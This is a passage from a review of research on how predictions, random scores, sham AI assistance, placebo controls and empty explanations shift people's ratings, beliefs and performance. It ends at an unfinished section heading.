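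The average rating given by other users influences people's own ratings about as much as a personal prediction does, and showing both has no more influence than showing one. *Effects of Personalized and Aggregate Top-N Recommendation Lists on User Preference Ratings* reports laboratory tests of lists of the items that a person should like most. According to the review, these lists shifted later ratings when they included predicted scores, but had no detectable effect without them.

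Much of this work comes from one group, so independent tests are especially valuable. *Visual and Social Anchoring in a Framed Online Rating Experiment* (2025) reports an economic experiment in which high anchors raised people's ratings but low anchors had no effect. The increase was greater in a social setting, where participants trusted the anchors more. This supports the idea that trust matters, but not the finding that recommendations that are too high or too low shift ratings equally.

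### Recommendations picked at random

A recommendation can also influence which item people choose. In *Investigating Mere-Presence Effects of Recommendations on the Consumer Choice Process*, Köcher, Jannach and colleagues (2016) built two fictitious online shops, one with 18 backpacks and one with 24 hotels. They asked 164 people to choose a backpack and 239 others to choose a hotel. Half of the participants in each shop saw one item marked as a recommendation, which the researchers had picked at random. Nothing in the label suggested that the item had been picked at random.

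Only 6.7 percent of people chose the recommended backpack and 3.8 percent the recommended hotel. Random choice would have given 5.6 and 4.2 percent, so almost nobody chose an item because of the label itself. But people tended to choose items that resembled the recommended one. The chosen backpack weighed 2.26 kg on average when the recommended one weighed between 1.7 and 2.8 kg, and 2.60 kg when the recommended one weighed between 2.9 and 4.0 kg.

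For each extra kilogram the recommended backpack weighed, the backpack people chose weighed about 0.26 kg more. The pattern was similar but weaker for volume and price. For hotels, people's choices followed the recommendation in price, distance from the city centre and guest rating, but not in star category. Köcher and colleagues suggest that people may already have had a firm idea of how many stars they wanted. People who knew more about backpacks or hotels were no less susceptible.

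A shop that counted only purchases of the recommended item would conclude that its recommendations had no effect. A follow-up paper, *New Hidden Persuaders* (Köcher, Jugovac and colleagues, 2019), traced the effect to attention, finding that people look more closely at options similar to the recommended one. Someone who sees a light backpack recommended may spend longer comparing light backpacks and then buy one of those, even if they never believed the recommendation was good advice. So far, nobody in these studies has chosen an item after learning that the recommendation was random, so the studies can't completely separate attention from trust.

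Random recommendations also made some people more confident. The link between seeing a recommendation and confidence in the choice was 0.15 for backpacks, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This was only just significant. People who saw a recommendation also found it easier to choose a backpack. For hotels, the link with confidence was 0.08 and not significant. Köcher and colleagues suggest that a recommendation matters more when the choice is hard, and participants said choosing a backpack was hard. But 0.15 and 0.08 are close enough that the true effect could be the same in both shops. The participants were mostly students, and nobody paid for a backpack or a hotel room.

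### How shifted ratings become data

A commercial recommender system learns from ratings that its own predictions may have shifted. Suppose that 1,000 people would each give a film 3 stars if they saw no prediction, and that the system wrongly predicts 4 for all of them. If each person moves 0.35 of the way towards the number shown, the average rating will be 3.35. The prediction was off by 1 star, but the ratings make it look off by only 0.65. Collecting more ratings doesn't fix this, because averaging cancels random differences between people but not a shift they all share.

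Now suppose the system learns by predicting the average of all its past ratings. The next 1,000 people see 3.35 and give the film about 3.12, which makes the prediction look even more accurate. The error shrinks because people resist about two thirds of it each time, but the inflated early ratings stay in the average. After eight such groups, the prediction would still be 0.1 stars too high. If the prediction had not influenced anyone, the first group would have corrected it completely.

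The same rating can also reflect different opinions. Suppose one person sees a prediction of 4, another sees 2, and both give the film 3 stars. With the same 0.35 pull, the first would have given it about 2.5 stars without seeing a prediction, and the second about 3.5. A system that matches people by their ratings would treat them as having the same taste.

On a real platform, predictions also affect what people watch. If the platform wrongly predicts 2 stars for a film, few people may choose it, and few ratings will arrive to correct the mistake. In *Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems' Performance*, Zhou, Zhang and Adomavicius (2023) simulated a system that learns from shifted ratings over time. Its predictions became less accurate, and its simulated users ended up with less relevant and less varied items. Large shifts did disproportionate damage, and less popular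 items were affected more. The researchers chose the size of the shift, so the simulation is evidence of what such shifts do but not of how common they are. They also found that past ratings alone are unlikely to be enough to remove the bias.

*You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used data from MovieLens, a film recommendation site that had asked members how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen. For 551 of these forecasts, the member later rated the film. The members' forecasts had a correlation of 0.69 with the later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions. Members ignored 98.8 percent of the requests for a forecast, so those who answered may have been unusually sure of their taste. Still, someone who moves a rating towards the site's prediction is usually moving towards the less accurate source. The 0.34 may even overstate the site's accuracy,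 if its predictions pulled some of the ratings towards them.

Early ratings can also steer a market when everyone rates honestly. In an online experiment, Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2026, *Beyond the Stars*) found that average ratings raised buyers' earnings when all buyers had the same tastes. When tastes differed, ratings did not change average earnings but shifted money towards whichever type of buyer the early ratings happened to favour.

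## Random and false scores about oneself

Recommender systems make predictions about films and songs, while other software gives people readings of themselves, such as how they feel, how well they slept or whether they are likely to repay a loan. Several experiments suggest that many people will defer to a reading that carries no information, even when it is about their own mood, which nobody else can access as directly.

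### A gauge that moves at random

The mood gauge described at the start, which Springer and colleagues called the E-meter, is the simplest case. As people wrote about three emotional events, each longer word moved the gauge slightly up or down, so it showed short trends while slowly drifting to one side. Because short words had no effect, the algorithm seemed to skip uninformative ones such as "the" and "of".

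Many users tested the gauge while they wrote. One saw it rise after the words "father" and "trust" and concluded that it treated family and trust as good things. A gauge that moves at random goes the expected way half the time, so a quarter of the people who try two words will see both come out right. Another user added a couple of cheerful words to a gloomy text and was impressed when the gauge barely moved. That test could not have failed, because a rise would have suggested that the algorithm understood the new words, and the lack of one suggested that it understood the whole text.

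Users also found excuses for readings that didn't fit. One person wrote, "I did not give it enough to work with". Another called the gauge "somewhat inaccurate" because one of the three events had been unpleasant, then decided it was "rather accurate" because the other two had been happy. Three people wrote as if the algorithm could detect real feelings that their words didn't show. One of them thought the text alone deserved a nearly neutral reading, but explained the very negative one by saying that the week had been emotionally hard.

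This was a small pilot with 12 users. The first four were contacts of the researchers, who changed the system after each one, and the other eight were volunteers from Reddit. Nobody used a working gauge for comparison. Nearly twice as many people rated the gauge accurate as inaccurate, but a randomly drifting gauge ends up on the correct side for about half its users, who then have some reason to call it accurate. The comments are therefore more useful than the median rating of 5 out of 7, because they show how people reasoned when the gauge was wrong.

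Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, built a version that worked, though not very well. They trained it on 6,249 diary entries whose writers had rated their own mood, and its readings were off by about 16 points out of 100 on average. Some users saw each word highlighted in a colour that showed how it had affected the reading. *User Perceptions of Intelligent Systems*, Springer's summary of the two projects, reports that the highlighting made accurate readings seem less accurate, and readings opposite to what the user felt seem more accurate. Apparently, an explanation can lead people to excuse a wrong answer.

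### A real measurement with an empty label

Hollis and colleagues' *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018) used a real sensor to measure 64 people's skin conductance, which rises when they sweat slightly. The researchers told some participants that this kind of reading was a sign of being "alert and engaged", told others that it was a sign of being "stressed", and gave a control group no interpretation. Participants' reports of their own emotions followed the label.

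Skin conductance carries information about how aroused someone is, but much less about whether the arousal is pleasant, because people sweat from excitement as well as worry. The researchers chose the label, so it gave no further information about which of the two a participant felt.

As with the E-meter, participants described testing the system but still deferred to it. Some overrode their own judgment because they thought the system had privileged information about their emotions. In a separate survey of 188 people, many expected stress and emotion trackers to measure their feelings objectively. People who expect this are responding reasonably to a false description when they give weight to the label, like the friend who trusts the mood gauge. We can't tell from the reports whether the label changed the emotion itself or only the word people chose for it. A racing heart before an exam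 is ambiguous, and someone who has just read that they are engaged may come to feel less worried.

### False heartbeats

EmotionCheck, a watch-like device from Cornell University, taps the wearer's wrist slightly more slowly than their heart beats. Its designer, Jean Costa, says in The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell researchers create mental health personal aid* (2018) that to people who aren't thinking about the taps, they feel like their own pulse. In an experiment with 67 people, the device lowered anxiety without distracting them. In a later experiment with a maths test, a slow beat reduced stress and improved performance, while a fast one had the opposite effect.

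*The calming effect of a new wearable device* (Azevedo, Bennett and colleagues, 2017) found that a slow, heartbeat-like vibration calmed people who had been given no reason to think the beat was their own. Two groups waited to give a speech while wearing a wristband that they believed was measuring their blood pressure. In one group, the band vibrated 20 percent slower than the wearer's heart rate at the start. That group reported less anxiety, and their skin conductance rose less, than the group whose band was switched off. People may simply relax to a slow rhythm, as they might to slow music, rather than notice a slow pulse and infer that they must be calm. But the experiment didn't test a fast vibration, so it can't show whether the slow rhythm mattered or any vibration would have had the same effect. Some of the researchers worked for the company behind the device.

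Other evidence on false heartbeats is less clear. The review *Physiological feedback technology for real-time emotion regulation* describes an experiment by Menyhart and Gleary, in which people with varying fear of heights walked towards the edge of a flat roof 20 metres up while receiving heartbeat feedback. Neither the speed nor the volume of the heartbeat made much difference by itself. At the loud volume, the slow heartbeat went with more anxiety than the fast one, and at the soft volume it went with less.

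### False sleep scores and genetic results

In *Placebo Sleep Affects Cognitive Functioning*, Draganich and Erdal (2014) gave 50 students a short lesson on sleep, telling them that people who spend less than 20 percent of the night in REM sleep, the stage associated with vivid dreams, do worse on tests of learning and memory, and that people who spend more than 25 percent do better. The researchers then attached sensors to each student, pretended to calculate the previous night's REM percentage, and told each one, at random, that it was either 16.2 or 28.7 percent. Next, the students heard a new digit every 1.6 seconds and had to add each one to the digit before it.

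Students given the low figure answered 22.1 of 50 questions correctly on average, and those given the high figure answered 34.8. The students' own ratings of how deeply they had slept did not predict their scores. The average in published norms is 36, so the high figure seems not to have raised scores, while the low one lowered them.

The experimenter knew which figure each student had received, and this could have influenced the results. In a second experiment, with 114 students, a different person who did not know the hypothesis gave the tests in another room. The gap on the addition test fell from 12.7 answers to 6.1, but was still statistically significant. Students with the high figure also listed more words that began with a given letter, 51 against 44. Two other tests, recalling digits and matching symbols to numbers, showed no significant effect. Lack of sleep rarely affects digit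 recall, but the symbol-matching result was a surprise because tired people do worse at that test.

Students may have guessed what the researchers wanted, and it is easy to do badly on purpose. To check for this, Draganich and Erdal asked 29 students only how well they had slept and let them know that the study was about sleep. Their ratings didn't significantly predict their test scores, so the researchers concluded that demand effects played no significant role. The check is weak, partly because the sample was so small that the correlation of 0.31 between the ratings and the addition scores has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.06 to 0.61. More importantly, those students had not had a lesson on how badly poor sleepers perform.

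In *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports* (2018), Gavriloff and colleagues found that false sleep scores changed how people felt, but they found no clear effect on performance. In their study, 63 people with insomnia wore a watch that gave them a false report on their sleep when they got up. By the evening, those given a bad report felt 0.79 standard deviations less alert and 0.55 standard deviations sleepier than those given a good one. On a test of vigilance, the groups differed by only 0.12 standard deviations. With a sample of this size, the true difference could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.6, so this result neither contradicts nor supports Draganich and Erdal's findings.

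Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022), in *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, asked 54 self-described good sleepers to keep a sleep diary for a week. Each then received an e-mail with a score that an algorithm had supposedly calculated from the diary. Some got 92 out of 100 in green with a smiling face, and others got 22 out of 100 in red with an unhappy one. Among the 46 people with complete data, the score had no detectable effect on how much their minds raced at bedtime, on their anxiety or on their reports of their sleep over the following week.

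This experiment differed from both earlier ones. Participants saw one e-mail instead of wearing a device, and the researchers did not measure how alert people felt the next day, the measure on which Gavriloff and colleagues had found their effect. Robson and colleagues suggest that healthy sleepers may be somewhat protected against bad news about their sleep. However, their participants averaged 9.3 on a standard sleep questionnaire on which a score above 5 usually indicates poor sleep, so many of them may not have been healthy sleepers. The participants may also have doubted a score of 22 that came from their own diaries.

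Feedback can also lead people to rate their sleep better than measurements justify. In *Better than sham?*, a double-blind trial, 25 people with insomnia did 12 sessions of neurofeedback, in which they tried to increase a certain brain rhythm using a live display, and 12 sessions of sham training. According to Medical News Today, the sham sessions improved how people rated their own sleep as much as the real ones did, and brain recordings showed no improvement from either. Because everyone received both kinds of training, the trial can't show how much their ratings would have improved without any training.

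Turnwald and colleagues (2019) tested people for gene variants linked to obesity and then gave them a "high-risk" or "protected" result at random. In one experiment, 116 people exercised before and after receiving a result about their capacity for exercise. In the other, 107 people ate a meal and received a result about how easily they feel full. They reported that the random results changed people's endurance and their bodies' response to food to match the supposed risk, and sometimes had a larger effect than the real genes did.

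### How an empty score can come true

People can change in response to a score about themselves, whereas an anchor can't change the length of a river, and anyone who estimates that length badly can look it up. The false REM figures never became true, since the students had already slept, but the prediction that went with them, that poor sleepers would do badly on the test, did.

A self-fulfilling score becomes accurate because people change their behaviour after seeing it. Suppose half of a lender's customers would repay on time, and the lender labels each customer "reliable" or "unreliable" by tossing a coin. If the customers never learn their labels, half of each group will repay, and the label has a likelihood ratio of 1. Now suppose the customers see their labels, and as a result 60 percent of the "reliable" ones repay and 40 percent of the "unreliable" ones do. The labels are now right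 60 percent of the time, and a "reliable" label has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, for repayment.

An auditor with only the lender's records would correctly conclude that the labels predict repayment. To find out that the labels carried no information when the lender assigned them, the auditor would need a group of customers who never saw their labels. A wrong film prediction can similarly appear accurate because it shifts the ratings people report, but the lender in this example actually loses money.

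### Borrowers who saw their own prediction

Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, tested this idea in a game played for real money. An investor has 10 units, worth 10 cents each, and can keep them or send them all to a borrower. If the investor sends them, the borrower receives 30 units and can return any amount, including nothing. All 566 participants in the main experiment played the borrower, and their decisions affected the payments of investors from an earlier pilot.

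Before the game, the borrowers filled in a questionnaire. Some groups then learned that a machine-learning model had used their answers to predict whether they would return more than 10 units, the point above which investing pays off. In other groups, the prediction came from a rule based on human experts' judgments. Some borrowers learned that the investor had seen the prediction before deciding, and others that the investor had not.

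Borrowers in these groups did not know their own prediction when they decided. They stated how much they would return if the prediction was favourable and how much if it was unfavourable, and only the decision that matched their actual prediction counted. Everyone therefore responded to both a right and a wrong prediction. Although the model had some skill, differences between the people who actually received each prediction don't affect the average responses, because each average covers the whole group.

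Borrowers who saw no prediction returned 12.15 units on average and thought that the investor expected 12.56. The other groups' averages were as follows.

| Source of the prediction | Had the investor seen it? | Returned if favourable | Returned if unfavourable | What borrowers thought the investor expected, if unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | No | 13.22 | 10.45 | 9.14 |
| Model | Yes | 13.45 | 9.13 | 5.79 |
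| Human experts | No | 13.58 | 10.74 | 10.27 |
| Human experts | Yes | 13.77 | 12.03 | 6.37 |

Bauer and Gill offer two explanations. The first is anchoring, in which borrowers use the prediction as a starting point for judging what others expect of them, even if nobody else has seen it. The model's private predictions did significantly shift what borrowers thought the investor expected, in both directions. The predictions' effects on the money returned were smaller and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

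Bauer and Gill found no sign that borrowers who thought the prediction more accurate changed their beliefs more. Those borrowers should have done so if they had treated the prediction as evidence about what was expected. But Bauer and Gill describe their evidence as consistent with anchoring, not conclusive, and they can't rule out that some people just like to prove a prediction right. Borrowers also decided for both predictions in one sitting, which may have suggested to them that their two answers should differ.

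The second explanation is a moral excuse, which economists call moral wiggle room. Suppose the model predicts that you will return 10 units or less, and the investor sees this and sends you the money anyway. You can tell yourself that the investor doesn't mind losing it. These borrowers thought that the investor expected only 5.79 units back. The belief is convenient but odd, because an investor who expected so little would have done better to keep the original 10. When the prediction was favourable, by contrast, borrowers returned about the same amount whether or not the investor had seen it.

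Borrowers seem to have used the excuse only when the prediction came from the model. When an investor had ignored the human experts, borrowers also thought the investor expected little, but they returned about as much as people who had seen no prediction. Bauer and Gill suggest that borrowers took the investor's decision as a sign of real kindness, because they assumed investors trusted experts more than algorithms. In fact, investors trusted both equally. Their explanation fits the borrowers' survey answers, but it came after the fact, and borrowers may instead have wanted to prove the experts wrong.

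The predictions changed behaviour mainly when they were wrong. Bauer and Gill used a survey question to sort borrowers into generous and selfish types. This method was rough, correctly predicting the behaviour of 63 percent of borrowers who had seen no prediction. When the investor had seen the model's prediction, generous borrowers who got an unfavourable prediction returned 31 percent less than generous borrowers who got none, and selfish borrowers who got a favourable prediction returned 32 percent more than selfish borrowers who got none. Correct predictions made no significant difference to either type.

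Disclosure therefore made the model look better than it was. A standard measure of its skill, on which 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.567 when borrowers saw no prediction to 0.603 when they and the investor both knew it. Disclosure also made ignoring the model costly. Investors who trusted a borrower despite an unfavourable prediction got back 9.13 units on average, less than the 10 they could have kept. Without disclosure, the average was 12.15. Investors who learned from this experience would start to follow the model, and could not see that disclosing the prediction had caused part of their losses. In the pilot, investors went against an unfavourable prediction about 15 percent of the time.

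The borrowers played once, anonymously, and earned about $3 each. Real borrowers have contracts and credit records to consider, and Bauer and Gill expect the effect to be largest where people can change their behaviour without serious consequences. For example, someone who gets a loan despite a poor score, and then learns about the score, may not default but may pay late.

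## AI help that does nothing

False sleep scores and repayment predictions describe the people who receive them. Other software is meant to help people do something, such as solve a puzzle or aim a mouse pointer. To isolate the effect of promising people help, researchers use sham AI, a system presented as AI assistance that does nothing or answers at random. Any improvement with a system that does nothing must come from the people using it.

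### What expecting help can change

A person who thinks an AI is making a set of puzzles easier may stay with a hard one for longer, concentrate better or feel less nervous, and so solve more. The belief could also lead them to solve fewer, because someone who thinks the machine is doing part of the work may try less hard. Or it could change behaviour without making it better or worse. In *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, people who expected a sham device to sharpen their thinking took more risks.

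Expectation can also change how well people think they did without changing how well they actually did. After 40 puzzles, few people know their exact score, and they may guess it from what they expected. Experimenters therefore ask people beforehand how well they expect to do, ask them afterwards how well they think they did, and record their actual scores. A rise in expected performance shows only that people believed the description of the tool. It counts as a placebo effect only if it also raises their later estimates or their actual scores.

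### Word puzzles with an imaginary assistant

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, measured all three. For their first experiment, they recruited 369 people online to unscramble 20 words, with 45 seconds for each. One group read that it would get no help. Another read that the software would make the puzzles easier after wrong answers and harder after right ones. A third read that an AI would track their heart rate and facial expressions through the webcam and adjust the difficulty to their stress. In fact, everyone got the same 20 words in random order.

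Only the simpler story clearly raised people's ratings of their own performance, although the webcam story sounds more impressive. People who thought the software was responding to their mistakes had higher expectations than the group with no assistance, and afterwards they still rated their performance higher. The webcam group's ratings were not significantly higher at either point. Actual scores hardly differed, with the group with no assistance solving 70.6 percent of the puzzles, the group with the simpler story 71.1 percent, and the webcam group 67.6 percent. These figures cover the 255 people left after the researchers removed those who failed a quiz on the instructions or barely tried.

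The improvement people felt is hard to interpret because they had to compare themselves with the other groups, whose scores they never saw. Their answers afterwards may have done little more than repeat their earlier ones.

People given the simpler story could also have checked it, because a run of mistakes should have led to easier words. It didn't, yet they rated the puzzles as better adapted to them than the group with no assistance did (4.3 against 3.5 on a 7-point scale). Kosch and colleagues connect this to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it. A random order will often put an easy word after a mistake, just as the random mood meter often moved the way its users expected.

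In the second experiment, each person solved 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it. The researchers recruited 100 people and analysed data from 75 of them.

| Average out of 40 puzzles | Without the AI | With the supposed AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to solve | 21.1 | 24.4 |
| Solved | 24.3 | 24.5 |

People expected to solve about three more puzzles with the AI than without it, but they solved the same number either way. Afterwards, they still rated their performance with the AI more highly. Their forecast for the AI round was about right, but they underestimated how well they would do alone.

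This null result is less precise than planned. Kosch and colleagues chose a sample size to detect a gap of about 3 percentage points, but people's scores varied between the two rounds much more than expected. Judging from the averages and the reported test statistic, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −5 to +6 points, or roughly two puzzles either way.

Kosch and colleagues see a hint of an effect on performance in the correlation of 0.28 between how much people expected to gain from the AI and how much they did gain. But they did not assign people to high or low expectations. Someone who knows that they improve with practice may expect to do better in the second round and then do so, with or without an AI.

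Other placebo research has found a similar difference between how people feel and how they score. Kosch and colleagues cite a study in which people who thought they had taken Ritalin, a drug that improves focus, expected to do better but didn't. They also cite an analysis of 130 medical studies suggesting that placebos change what patients report more than what doctors can measure.

### Faster answers with an AI that was never there

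In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) used a task that should reveal small changes in attention. A letter flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second before a scribble covered it, and the person pressed a key to say which of two letters it had been, such as E or F. Each of 64 people did this 400 times, wearing electrodes on their fingers. The pace was always random, but for half of the trials the screen showed that an AI was active and adapting the pace to their stress. For the other half, it showed that the AI was off and the pace random.

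The researchers told 31 participants that the AI system was reliable and had improved other people's performance. They told the other 33 that it was unreliable and had made people perform worse and feel more stressed. Both groups still thought they did better with the AI, estimating an average of 142 correct answers out of 200 with it on and 130 with it off.

Measured performance also improved, but by much less. The 58 people included in the analysis answered 90.1 percent correctly with the AI on and 89.4 percent with it off. That is between one and two extra letters out of 200, while people had estimated 13. Average response time fell from 611 to 604 milliseconds. The negative description had no detectable effect on either measure.

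### Evidence and thresholds

A faster response can mean that someone is guessing sooner, so Kloft and colleagues fitted a drift-diffusion model, which uses speed and accuracy together. The model treats a choice as a running tally of evidence that starts midway between two thresholds, one for each answer. The tally drifts towards the correct answer's threshold on average, but random noise pushes it back and forth. The person answers when it reaches either threshold.

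The accumulation rate is the average speed of the drift towards the correct answer. The distance between the thresholds measures how much evidence the person wants before answering. A third quantity, non-decision time, covers everything else, such as seeing the letter and pressing the key. In the simplest version, with the noise set to a standard size,

share correct = 1 / (1 + e^(−distance × rate))

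average decision time = distance / (2 × rate) × (2 × share correct − 1)

The invented values below give results close to those in the experiment, with a non-decision time of 200 milliseconds.

| | Distance | Rate | Correct | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.5 | 1.5 | 90.5% | 605 ms |
| Thresholds closer together | 1.3 | 1.5 | 87.5% | 525 ms |
| Thresholds further apart | 1.7 | 1.5 | 92.8% | 685 ms |
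| Higher accumulation rate | 1.5 | 1.7 | 92.8% | 577 ms |

Moving the thresholds trades speed against accuracy. A higher accumulation rate improves both, because the person gets more useful evidence out of each moment.

With the AI on, both the people who expected good help and those who expected bad help took in information faster (a higher accumulation rate) and were a little more careful (slightly wider thresholds). Their non-decision time was also shorter. Kloft and colleagues had predicted a change in thresholds, with the first group settling for less evidence and the second demanding more.

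The model doesn't show why the rate was higher. Kloft and colleagues suggest that the AI made people more confident, since other research links confidence to a higher rate. But people may also concentrate harder when they read that a machine is tracking their stress, whether or not they expect it to help. That would explain why the description of the AI didn't matter.

The researchers make a good argument that a demand effect can't explain the result, since it should have made those who had read the negative description do worse. Their evidence on belief supports them less well. After learning about the deception, 10 of the 64 said they had not believed in the AI and 27 said they had had some doubts, but the effect did not depend on these answers. If expecting help had caused it, the disbelievers should have improved less, although some may have claimed doubts they hadn't had at the time.

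It is also uncertain whether the effect would appear in a new group of people. The gap in response times was 0.12 standard deviations of the differences between individuals. With 58 people, that gives a t-statistic of about 0.9, and about 2 is usually needed to rule out chance. The analysis by Kloft and colleagues looks much more certain because it uses over 22,000 responses, but it only allows for some people being faster than others, not for people reacting differently to the AI. Practice also had about three times the effect of the AI, since people were 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the experiment.

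*Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, an announcement from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence, mentions an online replication with similar results. Participants in that study only reported what they expected and didn't do the letter task. All 90 people in the analysis read the negative description, and about half had to pass a quiz on it to continue. Those who didn't have to pass expected about 20 more correct answers out of 200 with the AI than without it. Those who had to pass expected almost no difference, though they still expected to be somewhat faster with the AI. So a warning can lower people's expectations when they take it in, but even then it didn't persuade them that the AI would make them worse.

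### An ordinary mouse sold as AI

Some computer mice are sold as AI products when their only AI feature is a button that opens a chatbot. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) tested the effect of such a label. They had 28 students click on targets with the same wired office mouse, described in three ways: as a plain mouse, as a mouse with an AI that smoothed and sped up the pointer, and as a mouse with an AI that also read signals from a sensor under the left hand. They staged a connection error to make the AI more believable.

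They scored the clicks with Fitts' law, which says that a target is harder to hit if it is further away or narrower:

difficulty in bits = log₂(distance / width + 1)

A target 50 pixels wide and 450 pixels away has a difficulty of log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits. Someone who takes 0.6 seconds to reach it has a throughput of 5.5 bits per second. The researchers adjusted the target width for the scatter in each person's clicks, so rushing and missing doesn't raise the score.

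| | Plain mouse | "Predictive AI" | "AI with biosensor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance, 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Throughput, bits per second | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |
| Missed clicks | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| Workload, 0 to 100 | 39 | 38 | 36 |
| Usability, 0 to 100 | 83 | 83 | 73 |

Expectations rose by two points on a 7-point scale, and nothing else clearly changed. The lower usability of the biosensor mouse was statistically significant on one test but not on another that suited the data better. If usability did drop, the cause may have been that people had to keep one hand on a sensor, rather than anything they believed.

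A standard questionnaire about each mouse showed no gain in perceived performance. In open interviews about the AI, however, many participants described the AI mouse as smoother or faster, and none suspected a trick. Perceived performance therefore depended on how the researchers asked about it.

### Why the experiments disagree

The researchers found that the sham AI improved people's speed in the letter experiment but not their scores in the other two. But response times fell by only about 1 percent in the letter task, and throughput rose by a similar amount with the biosensor mouse. Only the drop in response times counted as an effect, partly because of how the researchers analysed it.

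With 28 people, von Felten and colleagues had an 80 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, as they had planned. They would have needed about 550 people to have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.12 standard deviations. Their null result makes a large benefit from the label unlikely, but it doesn't rule out the tiny one that Kloft and colleagues reported.

Expectation also has more room to affect performance on some tasks than on others. Spotting a letter that appears for a twentieth of a second depends on paying attention at that instant, and researchers can time the answer to the millisecond. Extra effort helps less with a word puzzle if the word doesn't come to you, and the score records only whether it did. Students have used a mouse for years, so they may already be near their limit on mouse tasks.

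The design of the experiment also affects the results. In the first word-puzzle experiment, each person got one description, and the webcam story had no clear effect. In the second, each person worked with and without the AI, and the same story raised expectations and ratings. Having each person compare the two makes a difference easier to measure, but participants can also guess the purpose of the experiment more easily.

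### Settings that do nothing

Placebos also appear in commercial software. Around 2014, the dating site OkCupid showed some users high compatibility scores whatever their real scores were. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) report in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* that people who saw a high score were almost twice as likely to start and keep up a conversation as those who saw a low one.

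Social media users can rarely check whether an option like "see fewer posts like this" does anything. In *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues (2018) gave people a slider that supposedly changed how popular the posts in their feed were. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had a slider, whether it worked or just shuffled the posts. The slider that only shuffled posts raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a 7-point scale. When the feed didn't match what they had asked for, people often blamed themselves.

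Hsu and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, tried again with 762 American adults who browsed a Twitter feed for a minute, to find out why a useless slider would help. People might see the feed as better because they expect the slider to improve it. They might also enjoy clicking, like having control available even if they never use it, or prefer shuffled posts to chronological ones. To separate these explanations, the researchers gave some people a button that only swapped the first two threads, and others a shuffled feed with no setting.

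This time, the estimated gain in satisfaction from having a setting was about 0.13 points on a 7-point scale and very unlikely to be more than 0.45. Neither the swap button nor the shuffled feed made people noticeably happier. The small benefit appeared only among people who used a slider, working or not, and seemed to come from feeling more in control. Hsu and colleagues take this as support for an effect of expectation. But only 28 percent of those with the useless slider chose to touch it, and they may have differed from the others in ways the analysis didn't capture. The researchers also avoided asking people about their expectations, because asking can strengthen them.

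A follow-up with 123 Twitter users that followed the original procedure more closely also found little effect. One explanation for the larger original effect is that participants in that study saw only 10 posts at a time and could move the slider to see more. If so, the slider was useful to people who had run out of posts to read, even if it only shuffled the feed.

Research on choice also suggests that having a control doesn't always make people feel better off. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people, in which being able to choose rarely made them feel more likely to get a good outcome unless it actually improved their chances.

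### Reasons that explain nothing

An explanation, like a slider, can carry no information. In an experiment reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), someone asked 120 people at a university photocopier to let them go first. The person asking gave no reason, said they were in a rush, or said "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier. The favour was small if the person asking had fewer pages to copy than the person they interrupted, and big if they had more.

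| People who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Big favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

For a small favour, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. For a big favour, it did not help, which suggests that people listened to the reason when the request took more effort. The samples were small, averaging 20 people per group. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), a partial replication by the psychologist Valerie Folkes, found that people's answers depended on the reason given. *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, counts 1,514 citations of the original study and criticizes writers who repeat it without scepticism.

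In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and Krémer gave 30 people a prototype that recommended food with a real explanation, an empty one or none. People reported similar trust with the empty and the real explanations. But with about 10 people per group, the study could reliably detect only a difference of more than one standard deviation, so it could have missed a substantial difference between the two.

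Other experiments suggest that a poor explanation can reduce trust. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. People shown an AI's prediction with a plausible but bogus explanation were less likely to follow the AI than people shown no explanation. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. People can check an explanation, and if they do, a bad one lowers their trust in the system.

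*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written explanations on judges that were also language models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 explained forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use, and the same two models then judged how far off each forecast was. Some judges saw the explanation for that forecast, some saw one written for a different week, and some saw none.

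| | No explanation | Right explanation | Explanation of another week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 45.0% | 47.9% | 45.8% |
| Confidence, 1 to 5 | 3.81 | 3.95 | 3.90 |

The explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy. Matching explanations significantly raised the models' confidence. The increase from swapped ones just missed significance, and the difference between the two increases could be due to chance. This suggests that extra text makes these models state more confidence whatever it contains. The result isn't evidence about people, who may skim an explanation or notice that it describes the wrong week.

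### Comparing a tool with a fake one

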